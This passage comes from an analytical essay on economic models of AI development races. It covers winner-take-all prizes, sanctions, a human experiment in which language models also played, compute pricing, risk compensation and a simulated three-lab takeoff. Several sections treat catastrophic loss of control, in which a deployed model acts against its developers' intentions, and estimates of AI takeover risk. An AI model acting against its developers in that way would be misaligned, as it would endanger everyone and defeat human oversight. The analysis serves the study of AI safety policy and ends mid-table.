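Removing the last small part of the delay matters more than removing all the rest. When s is barely above 1, safety does not spread at any risk below 0.67. When s is exactly 1, careful and unsafe developers finish together and share the prize, so safety spreads at any risk above zero.

Even a small speed advantage wins the whole prize, because each developer keeps the same speed to the end and a tie requires finishing at the same moment. In a race of 100 rounds, an unsafe developer that is 1% faster than a safe one (s = 1.01) finishes after about 99 rounds and takes the entire prize. A later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), attributes the dilemma to unsafe developers always being able to win the big prize from safe ones.

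We can test how much depends on this by letting the unsafe developer take only a share q of the prize from a careful rival, who gets the rest when it finishes. (The share can also stand for the odds of winning outright.) Safety then spreads when

p > 1 − (3 − 2q)/[s(1 + 2q)].

This is an extension of the model, and at q = 1 it gives back the original boundary.

| Unsafe developer's share of the prize | Safety spreads above, s = 2 | Safety spreads above, s = 1.1 |
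|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Three quarters | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| In proportion to speed | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The last row divides the prize the way the model already divides the market b. The point at which all developers earn more by being safe does not depend on q, so it stays at 0.50 for s = 2 and 0.09 for s = 1.1. If the prize is shared according to speed, reducing s shrinks the middle region from 14 percentage points to 4. The region widens in the previous table because that table assumes the winner takes all. It narrows when a slightly slower developer gets a slightly smaller share. Luck has a similar effect in the one-shot model.

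So the kind of prize AI offers matters a great deal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly winner-take-all, meaning that the first to reach key capabilities captures disproportionate rewards, which could still be far less than all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats it as a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Several companies sell competing AI systems today, and that market looks more like b than B. A system that let its owner disable a rival state's weapons would be closer to B. Developers also act on what they expect, so if they mistakenly believed second place was worthless, they would race as if it were.

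### More rivals, shared disasters and sanctions

Adding developers makes the short race worse. With N teams, safety spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With five teams, the threshold is a risk of 0.94 when s = 1.5, and it would still be 0.91 if s were just above 1. It is this high because a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that skips safety precautions, and that team wins. The point above which everyone would earn more by being safe stays at 1 − 1/s, so the region between the two takes up most of the range.

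Han and colleagues find that making a disaster hurt rivals too has no effect in the short race, since a careful developer facing an unsafe one was going to get nothing anyway. In long races it encourages cutting corners, because a careful developer can lose its earnings through somebody else's disaster and so gains less from being careful. Conditional safety then spreads only above a risk of 0.5, up from 0.25. Free safety labor would again lower this threshold to zero.

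In the 2020 paper, Han and colleagues let careful developers slow down a rival that has cut corners, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or the press, but doing so also slows the careful developer. If both lose the same amount of speed, and this is enough to stop the unsafe developer altogether, neither ever finishes, so the unsafe developer no longer wins the prize from a careful one. If the prize is large enough, safety then spreads throughout the middle region. But the sanction also stops developers from cutting corners where the risk is low and they would all earn more by doing so.

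Careful developers can also reward each other by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up the recipient. The paper finds that rewards can promote safe choices without the same danger of holding back useful innovation. A lab could reward careful rivals this way by giving them its automated safety tools, as long as the tools saved time. Sanctions and rewards both require developers to know what their rivals are doing. In a variant that Han summarised in 2023, companies may sign binding safety pledges, and only those that break a pledge face sanctions.

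All of these versions assume that any developer is equally likely to meet and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed developers on networks instead. Using a grid, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, changed almost nothing. But unsafe play became much rarer, in both short and long races, when a few developers had many connections and most had few. Connections in the real AI industry are certainly unequal, so the basic model may overstate how readily corner-cutting spreads, though the simulated networks are not modelled on actual companies.

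### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had people play a version of this game, with the usual payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 per round. The experiment recruited 471 people online, and the analysis included 338 of them. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

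A player who won the race could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe move, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race always kept their round earnings.

Over an average race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each if the setback never happens, but only about 7 at a maximum risk of 90 percent. Mutual safety is better once the maximum risk is above roughly 13 percent. But each player still has a strong incentive to make a single unsafe move. A player who opens with an unsafe move and then stays safe beats an always-safe opponent by half a step. Over nine rounds, even a player in the 90 percent group would run only a 10 percent risk by doing this, and could expect about 99 points instead of 59.

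Players chose the unsafe move often, and the size of the risk made surprisingly little difference. From the second round on, they chose it 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The 10 percent group played less safely than the others, but the researchers added it later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original predictions.

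The rival's last move mattered more. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, the factor was only about 1.3 for players who had just been safe themselves, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

Despite the paper's title, the evidence on falling behind is weaker. In one specification, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance without a control for players' first moves. After a round in which a player had been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was that a lead slightly increased the odds of an unsafe move. The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to be reckless,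 since they could suffer a setback only if they caught up.

The evolutionary model predicts far sharper changes in behaviour as risk rises than people showed in the experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the model's main settings, players choose the unsafe move 98 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. The model matched people's behaviour only with much noisier imitation. Real developers might therefore respond gradually to cheaper or faster safety, rather than switching suddenly at a boundary.

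Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. These results are weak evidence of how AI systems would behave in a real race. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

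The game's payoffs also allow a rough comparison between cheaper and faster safety. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least 52 percent. If safety were free, that threshold would fall to 44 percent. If unsafe moves were only 10 percent faster, it would still be 50 percent, because the player in front wins all 100 points however small the lead. If they were no faster, it would drop to 13 percent.

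## When cheap labor also speeds up capability research

In the race models so far, safety can become cheaper or faster without changing capability research. But an AI agent that can debug a safety experiment can probably debug a training run too, so developers are unlikely to get one kind of help without the other. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy a single input and divide it between performance and safety. We can use this model to distinguish labor that becomes cheaper for every purpose from labor that becomes better at safety alone, which people often confuse.

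### One input with two uses

The input in the model is computing power. Jensen and colleagues chose it partly because it drives so much of AI progress, and partly because developers can more easily buy more chips than hire more researchers when prices fall. AI agents remove much of that difference, since a developer can get more labor from them by running more chips. So it seems fair to read the input as AI research labor, although the paper covers only computing power.

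A developer uses Xₚ units of the input to improve its system's performance p, and Xₛ units to improve its safety s:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

B and A are the productivity of the two kinds of work. The exponents β and α measure how fast the results grow as a developer adds labor. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the labor to double its performance. The safety level s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

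The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, and at θ = 2 it cuts them to a quarter. A negative θ would mean that more capable systems are safer.

Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice its rival's performance wins two times out of three. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer also loses an amount d. Developers pay a price r for each unit of the input, however they use it. In one version of the model any developer can cause the disaster, and in another only the winner can.

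The model does not include time, and a developer can always buy more labor. Safety work therefore costs money but does not directly reduce performance, and the conflict between safety and performance comes mainly from θ.

### When labor gets cheaper for every purpose

Suppose that the price falls for everyone. Developers buy more labor and put some of it into each use. The extra safety work improves the odds of avoiding a disaster, while the extra performance worsens them. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a cheaper input lowers safety if and only if

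θ > α/β.

This condition arises because multiplying both uses of labor by m multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by m^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is at θ = 1. Ten times the labor in both uses then multiplies the odds by about 1.8 at θ = 0.5 and by about 0.3 at θ = 2. A starting risk of 50 percent would fall to 36 percent in the first case and rise to 76 percent in the second. In equilibrium, developers also change how they divide their labor, which alters these figures but not the dividing line.

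The same fall in price can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. That is mildly encouraging, but it comes from chatbots that couldn't do much harm. Leike expected more capable models to need new alignment methods at some point, which would suggest a higher θ later on.

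### When labor gets better at safety alone

Supporters of automated safety research mostly expect a different change, in which AI systems make safety work more productive. In this model, that means a higher A. Jensen and colleagues don't report how a rise in A by itself changes the risk. They study developers who hold different beliefs about A, and in an appendix they find that the value of A can affect which developer is better to subsidize.

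We can still work out the direction from their result about prices. Suppose developers decide how much money to spend on each use, instead of how much labor to buy. If they are identical, a change in r or B affects their performance equally and leaves their chances of winning alone. The price and the two productivities then matter only through one combined number:

A·B^(−θ)·r^(θβ − α)

A rise in A lowers the risk whether θ is above or below α/β, provided that all developers share the rise. When θ is above α/β, a rise in A has the same effect on risk as a rise in the price, which makes the race safer. When θ is below α/β, it has the same effect as a fall in the price, which makes the race safer in that case.

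The table gives an example with two identical developers, where α = β = 0.5, only the winner can cause a disaster, and developers lose nothing in a disaster beyond the prize (d = 0). The race starts with a 20 percent risk of disaster. These figures come from solving the model's equations and are not in the paper.

| θ | Risk at the start | Labor ten times cheaper for both uses | Safety work ten times as productive | Developers wrongly believe safety work is ten times as productive |
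|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 14% | 5% | 34% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 37% |
| 2 | 20% | 23% | 10% | 53% |

Cheaper labor for both uses changes the risk very little in this example. At θ = 2 the risk can't rise above 25 percent however cheap labor gets, because beyond that point extra performance would reduce a developer's chance of a safe win. More productive safety work reduces the risk a great deal, and it would pass the risk test at every value of θ shown. The risk would have fallen further, to about 2 percent in every row, if developers had left their spending unchanged, but they used part of the improvement to compete harder on performance.

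AI labor could also raise B, the productivity of capability research. The combined number implies that if capability research becomes m times as productive, safety research must become m^θ times as productive just to keep the risk where it was. A tenfold improvement in capability research therefore requires about a threefold improvement in safety research at θ = 0.5, but a hundredfold improvement at θ = 2. When performance makes safety much harder, AI systems must improve safety research more than capability research to keep the risk from rising.

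The most worrying case is in the last column of the table, where developers believe that AI has made safety work ten times as productive when it has made no difference. They then spend less on safety or more on performance than they should, and the risk rises well above where it started. This mistake is easy to imagine if, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns, human reviewers miss errors in safety research done by AI. Even without automation, the value of A is uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers how an AI lab could promise to limit both its monthly risk and its delay, and finds that both promises depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

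### When one developer gets the cheap labor

Developers might not all get cheap labor at once. A company with an unusually good AI researcher might keep it for internal use, or a government might subsidize one company's chips. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for a single developer can bring the probability of avoiding disaster arbitrarily close to 1, provided that developers lose something in a disaster (d > 0). The discount has to be so large that the other developers can hardly compete. The favored developer then no longer needs to worry about performance and can use its cheap labor to make its system safe.

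Unless θ is fairly low, making one developer's labor cheaper raises the risk at first and lowers it only once that developer's advantage is overwhelming. In a plain-language summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen explains that a small advantage can be especially bad because the developers who are behind may try to catch up by giving up safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move, although this pattern did not appear in every analysis.

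The effect on safety also depends on which developer gets the discount. Suppose one developer already gets more performance from each unit of labor than its rival. If only the winner can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the stronger developer is better for safety than giving it to the weaker one in nearly all cases (whenever θ is above −1). It reduces the competitive pressure on the leader, whereas helping the weaker developer would make the race closer. If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the stronger one is better only when θ is high enough. At low θ, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap mainly leads the weaker one to cut back on it.

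Helping the more safety-conscious developer is not always the better choice, because its rival may take more risks to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that it is better to help the careful developer if its rival believes safety is far easier than the careful developer does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. When the two hold fairly similar beliefs, either one may be the better one to help.

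All these results warrant caution because Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with a general formula. Instead, they had a computer adjust each developer's plan in response to the other's until neither changed, then checked their claims at a limited number of sample values. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. The combined number above follows exactly from the equations, but the conclusion that a higher A always lowers the risk depends on their claim about prices.

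The model also fixes the size of the prize, so a developer values performance only because it helps beat rivals. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result about a very large discount is not strictly true if performance is valuable in itself. A company with no serious competitor might still want a more capable system to sell or to use for scientific research, and it could then react quite differently to safer technology.

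### Risk compensation

Economists call this reaction risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protection has made each risky step less dangerous. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to his, found little or no such effect. The evidence seems stronger for NASCAR stock-car racing, which Sobel and Nesbit studied in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010. Racing drivers have more to gain from going slightly faster than ordinary drivers do, since it makes them much more likely to win instead of just saving a few minutes.

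A developer can behave in the same way even without a rival. Suppose it chooses how valuable a system to build, V, and the probability of avoiding disaster is e^(−V/T), where T is the quality of the available safety technology. The more ambitious the system, the greater the danger, and better technology makes every system safer. What the developer already has is worth 1, and it loses everything in a disaster. Its expected payoff is then

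(1 + V)·e^(−V/T),

which is greatest at V = T − 1, or at V = 0 if T is below 1. The table shows its choices with and without a limit on how valuable a system it can build.

| Safety technology, T | V chosen, no limit | Risk of disaster | V chosen, limit of 3 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 3 | 31% |
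| 16 | 15 | 61% | 3 | 17% |

When the technology is poor, the developer builds nothing and there is no risk. Better technology makes it worth building something, so the risk rises. If the developer had kept V at 1 while T doubled from 2 to 4, the risk would have fallen from 39 to 22 percent. Instead it chose a more ambitious system and the risk rose to 53 percent. Aviation probably went through a similar stage. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, very few people would fly, so fewer would die in crashes.

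By its own standards, the developer is better off each time the technology improves, because it gets a more valuable system in return for the danger. But other people share the danger and may see little of the benefit. The result also depends on how much the developer has to lose. If it placed no value on what it already had, it would always choose V = T, and the risk would stay at 63 percent however good the technology became.

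However, suppose there is a limit on what the developer can build. Once it is building the most valuable system it can, it can't trade any more safety for capability, so every improvement in T reduces the risk. With a limit of 3, the risk falls from 53 to 17 percent as T goes from 4 to 16.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) model the same problem with competing companies in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, describes a hypothetical case in which safety researchers discover a fairly cheap way to align many AI systems. Everyone learns of it, yet a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. The discovery made systems safer at any given level of performance, but each company then moved to a higher-performing, riskier system to beat its rivals. In the model, this response can cancel the discovery's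 entire safety benefit.

Modeling Cooperation expects competition to increase risk compensation in many cases, though risk compensation can also happen without it. A lone developer that uses safety improvements to gain performance gets only the value of a better system, while a racing developer also gets a better chance of winning the prize from its rival. That better chance is worth a lot to each developer but nothing to them as a group, because it lowers the rival's chance. Harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation also make risk compensation worse.

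In the model with companies, a safety advance can increase the total risk, but only under two restrictive assumptions. The advance has to work at every level of performance, and the winner of the race has to depend on performance in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The single-developer example in the table makes an increase in risk look much more ordinary, but it assumes that a developer will stay out altogether when safety technology is poor, which few AI companies seem likely to do.

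The most important factor for automated safety research is the limit that Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the point at which higher performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety already operate there, so any safety advance makes them safer. Companies that limit performance for safety's sake operate below the boundary, and a small advance may just encourage them to increase performance. Only a very large advance is sure to make them safer, because they can reach the boundary with some of the safety gain left over. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good at the least careful companies.

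It's hard to say how close today's developers are to the boundary. If they are already building the most capable systems they can, risk compensation can't lead them to build much more capable ones. Anthropic says it has given up revenue and part of its lead for safety, which suggests that at least one company is sometimes below the boundary. Companies are also likely to hold back more as their systems become more dangerous, so there would be more restraint for them to abandon as safety technology improves.

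AI labor can also move the boundary. In the table, doubling T from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 53 to 31 percent if the limit stays at 3. If the same AI systems also raise the limit to 7, the developer builds the more valuable system and the risk rises to 58 percent. The original model leaves out the possibility that a safety advance helps researchers push out the boundary. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, though probably less than for companies far below the boundary. The possibility that the boundary moves seems much more serious when the advance comes from agents that can also do capability research.

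This result is less favorable than the one from Jensen and colleagues' model, in which more productive safety work always made identical developers safer. The models differ mainly in why developers want performance. In Jensen and colleagues' model, they want it only to beat one another, and because more performance doesn't make the prize any larger, there is a limit to how much risk they will accept for it. Here, a more capable system is worth more in itself, so safer technology leads developers to take on projects they would previously have left alone. AI companies have both motives, so neither model is enough by itself.

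### Does a more capable developer spend more on safety?

Faster capability research could plausibly make developers more careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer with a safety budget, meaning the amount of usefulness it will sacrifice for safety. If each further gain in its rate of progress is worth less to it than the last, a more powerful developer will use more of its resources on safety because it has less need for extra speed.

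The argument fits what Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls a rushed reasonable developer. This developer has the right beliefs and priorities but can't simply stop, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and the developer believes that letting it catch up would be disastrous.

Suppose a developer needs 12 months of capability research to finish its system, and its rival will finish in 18. The developer can then spend up to 6 months on safety without losing. If AI agents double the speed of only the developer's capability research, that research takes 6 months and leaves 12 for safety. But if the rival gets equally good agents, it finishes in 9 months, and the developer has only 3 for safety. If the agents also doubled the speed of safety research, the developer could do 6 months' worth of safety work in those 3, but it couldn't finish a trial that takes 6 months however many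 agents work on it.

Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread between companies through their products, staff who change jobs, conversations, and hacking. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that keeps a large private advantage, which agrees with the result about a very large discount for one developer. It is much weaker for AI labor that every company can rent.

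It also relies on the developer being reasonable. Redwood Research considers a second kind of developer that cares less about these risks and takes precautions because others pressure it to. If the pressure comes from knowledgeable employees who can choose which precautions to demand, they will ask for the ones that provide the most safety for a given cost. Cheaper precautions then lead to more safety, much as they would at a reasonable company.

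If the pressure comes from people with other beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the developer will choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them. A law might require an expensive test that does little, while the company ignores a cheap one that would do more. Redwood Research thinks cost would still be an important influence on which precautions a company adopts, but perhaps not the main one. Whether outsiders can understand and verify a precaution may matter more. If developers decide on these grounds, automating safety work to make it cheaper would help less than the race models imply.

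Redwood Research thinks both kinds of situation will occur. It also expects companies to impose a very high risk of AI takeover, around 10 or 20 percent per year. If that's right, a larger safety budget could reduce the risk a good deal and still leave it too high for most people to call the race survivable.

### When developers divide a fixed pool

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer that wants more safety can buy more labor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead study firms whose resources are limited, so whatever they put into safety delays their arrival at artificial general intelligence (AGI).

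In their model, firms shift towards speed as more of them join the race. Until the market reaches a critical size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the danger. Beyond that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm, yet firms continue to race. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

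The same critical size determines whether giving every firm more resources raises or lowers the danger. The article suggests that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as on capability. They would likely do so because they still have something worth protecting. Firms that expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, and race only because others do, have less reason to spend the extra resources on safety.

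We can treat cheap AI labor as an increase in every firm's resources, since each chip and person gets more done. It would then make a race between a few developers safer and a race between many developers more dangerous, while speeding up both. If AI agents let a small company do research that used to need a staff of thousands, more companies could also join the race, which would push everyone towards speed. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support that lets the rest pursue both safety and capability.

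In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and all of them may end up better off. Automated safety labor would help here only if a company could show its rivals that it was really using it for safety.

The choice between speed and safety is simpler in this model than in a real company. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the firms choose only once, so the model can't show safety knowledge building up during the race. Real companies also use chips to serve customers, who receive 45 percent of a lab's computing power in Gan's example. If a lab diverts chips from serving customers to safety research, its capability research continues on schedule. Its service gets worse and it loses revenue, but it doesn't directly fall behind in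 the race.

Gan estimates the effect for a single regulated lab that would otherwise face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk would fall to 51 percent if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the lab did much of the extra safety research early. The scenario doesn't include a rival that responds. A racing lab could also use the chips that would have served those customers to go faster, so diverting them improves safety only if something stops the lab from doing that.

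Even a lab that puts the chips into safety research may speed up capability research, because some work advances both. InstructGPT's training made it more useful to customers as well as better aligned. Gan finds that a regulator who doesn't yet know how safety research works loses little by committing to a fixed division of chips, unless safety work also advances capability. Work that advances both is attractive to a racing developer, who may lose no ground by doing it. But the resulting system is more capable and, if θ is high, harder to make safe.

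## How much of the safety gain a race gives back

Racing developers may respond to better safety technology by taking more risk, but the models so far don't show how much of the improvement would remain. Gan estimates this using a simulated race between three AI labs. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs speed up and lose roughly 30 percent of the risk reduction they would have had at their old speed. Even with the remaining reduction, the race is far more dangerous than development under a common speed limit.

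### How speed turns into danger

The race begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Gan calls this stretch the takeoff period and measures capability, F, from 0 at its start to 1 at its end. Each lab has computing power K, which doubles every six months whatever the lab does. It puts a share x into capability research and divides the rest between safety research and customers. Capability grows at the rate

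φ(F)·√(xK),

where φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times as many chips to double its speed. Better models help too, and by the end they make research ten times as fast for the same number of chips. A lab that uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety finishes in 18 months. It takes about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 to do the rest.

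The danger is a catastrophic loss of control over AI, and it has two sources. A model already in use has new opportunities every month to act against its developers' intentions. Each advance to a stronger model is also dangerous in itself, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both. The hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed]·e^(−S),

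where h is the monthly hazard of holding a level of capability and k is the hazard of each unit of capability gained. A slower lab is exposed to the first hazard for longer and has to climb the same distance, but it knows more by the time it reaches each level.

When safety research gets 5 percent of computing power, the safety yield (the knowledge gained per month at a given effort) is 0.086. A year of research at that rate adds about 1.03 to safety knowledge, S, which reduces every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. At full speed, the hazard adds up to 1.39 over the 18 months, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

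### What a lab wants in return for a month

Suppose a racing lab considers finishing one month later than 18 months. The extra knowledge would lower its cumulative hazard by about 0.108, while the longer exposure would raise it by about 0.026. The net reduction is 0.083 after rounding, or 8.3 percent a month in Gan's units. (A month of research also happens to cut later hazards by about 8 percent, but that is a proportion of whatever hazard remains, not an amount.)

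The lab weighs this against two disadvantages of delay. A payoff that comes a month later is worth r = 0.25 percent less, and the lab becomes less likely to win a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, with κ = 0.075, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

When three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and a month's delay lowers a lab's chance by about 1.7 percentage points. In the calibration, the prize is worth three times what a lab has without it, so the lower chance reduces the lab's expected value by 2.5 percent. Lateness reduces it by another 0.25 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. For N labs, the loss is r + κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry.

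A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have, and each lab produces only one Nth of the danger. If a lab cuts its own hazard by 8.3 percent, the hazard it faces from the whole industry falls by only a third of that. So its own cut has to be N times as large as the cost of the month, and a racing lab accepts the delay only if the month cuts hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs this is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. Gan calls it the racing hurdle.

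If all the labs follow the same rule on research shares, they arrive together, so delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize, and every lab benefits from the full reduction in hazard. The only remaining drawback of delay is arriving later, so the labs jointly accept another month whenever it cuts hazard by at least r, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab requires a cut 33 times as large before it accepts another month.

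| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The middle rows each remove one cause of racing. Either change alone would slow the labs a lot, because the two causes multiply each other. When a lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, every private gain from speed, including the better chance at the prize, weighs three times as much in its decision. If labs published their capability findings in full and immediately, both causes would disappear, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would move all of them forward.

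The risk also depends on the number of labs. Two labs would race at 11 percent and face a 53 percent risk. Four would put everything except their safety share into capability research and face an 81 percent risk.

### When safety research becomes more productive

Neither hurdle depends on the safety yield. More productive safety research increases how much a month of delay reduces the hazard, but a racing lab still requires an 8.3 percent reduction to accept that delay.

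Gan tests higher yields from safety effort while holding the prize and the underlying dangers fixed. Of these race models, this test comes closest to the case for automated safety research, in which the same effort produces more safety. The last column of the table shows the risk when a common rule sets the best shared pace for the labs.

| Safety yield | Risk if labs kept their old speed | Capability research share when racing | Risk when racing | Share of the gain given back | Risk under a common rule |
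|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% | 4.3% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% | 3.5% |

A higher yield has two opposing effects on the value of delay. Each month of research removes a larger fraction of the hazard ahead, but there is less hazard to remove. At the baseline racing speed, the second effect slightly outweighs the first, so delay becomes a little less valuable and labs speed up until another month is again worth 8.3 percent.

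At 1.25 times the baseline yield, the arrival formula implies that labs finish in about 17 months instead of 18. Losing that month takes away 3 of the 12 percentage points they would have gained.

At twice the yield, the offset is smaller than at 1.5 times because the labs can't go any faster. They already put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the other 5 percent is reserved for safety. Faster racing therefore can't offset any further improvement in the yield, as with the companies at the performance boundary in the last section. Extending Gan's equations beyond the values in the paper gives a racing risk of about 19 percent at three times the yield and 9 percent at four times.

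But labs using 95 percent have no computing power left for customers. They can accept this only because Gan assumes they don't care about revenue. A real company would need the income, so it would probably stop speeding up earlier and give back less of the safety gain.

We can also ask what happens if AI labor makes capability research more productive. In this model, doubling its productivity by itself wouldn't change the risk at all. The labs would still want to finish in 18 months, because another month would still be worth exactly 8.3 percent, and they could do it with an eighth of their computing power instead of half. (This and the next calculation follow from the equations but are not in the paper.)

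Faster capability research raises the risk once labs have no more chips to add. If safety and capability research both became twice as productive, the labs would finish in a little over 13 months and face a risk of about 49 percent, compared with 44 percent if only safety research improved. Both results, like those of Jensen and colleagues, assume that labs don't value a more capable system for its own sake.

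### When labs spend more on safety

A separate test holds the yield fixed and raises all three labs' safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. Racing risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, which again leaves nothing for customers. If capability research had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent by the same equations, so the increase cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. A common rule with the same safety share would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

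Using five times the computing power to run five times as many automated safety researchers would make safety research only 1.6 times as fast here. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated chips, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

In a companion paper on dividing computing power, Gan also notes that safety learning depends on the share of chips, not their number. A lab's stock of chips grows eightfold during the takeoff period, but this doesn't speed up safety research if the share stays fixed. That assumption is pessimistic if AI agents do most of the work and more chips mean more agents.

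Gan uses the safety-share test to judge the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an accord can lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but it doesn't change each lab's reason to hurry.

### The three tests of survival

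The full-safety test doesn't apply directly, because Gan fixes each lab's safety effort and lets the lab choose only its speed. The nearest equivalent is whether labs would keep to the common pace without a rule, and they wouldn't at any yield. At that pace, another month cuts hazard by 0.25 percent, but a racing lab would take the extra month only if it cut hazard by 8.3 percent. If one lab kept to the common pace anyway, its two rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent.

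Higher yields pass the risk test. Doubling the yield lowers the racing risk by 31 percentage points, to 44 percent, even after the labs have sped up. But few people would call a 44 percent chance of catastrophe survivable, and the risk drops below 10 percent only when the yield is about four times the baseline.

The result of the gap test depends on which agreement we compare the race with. The gap between racing and the common rule in the table shrinks from 69 points to about 40 when the yield doubles. But that rule stretches the takeoff period to 69 months at the baseline yield and about 40 months at twice the yield, and a rival outside the agreement might overtake the labs long before it ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate that such a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped.

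Gan also considers a common rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months, to month 30. At the baseline yield, it lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent. The table's other figures for this rule come from applying the paper's equations to the higher yields.

| Safety yield | Racing | Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
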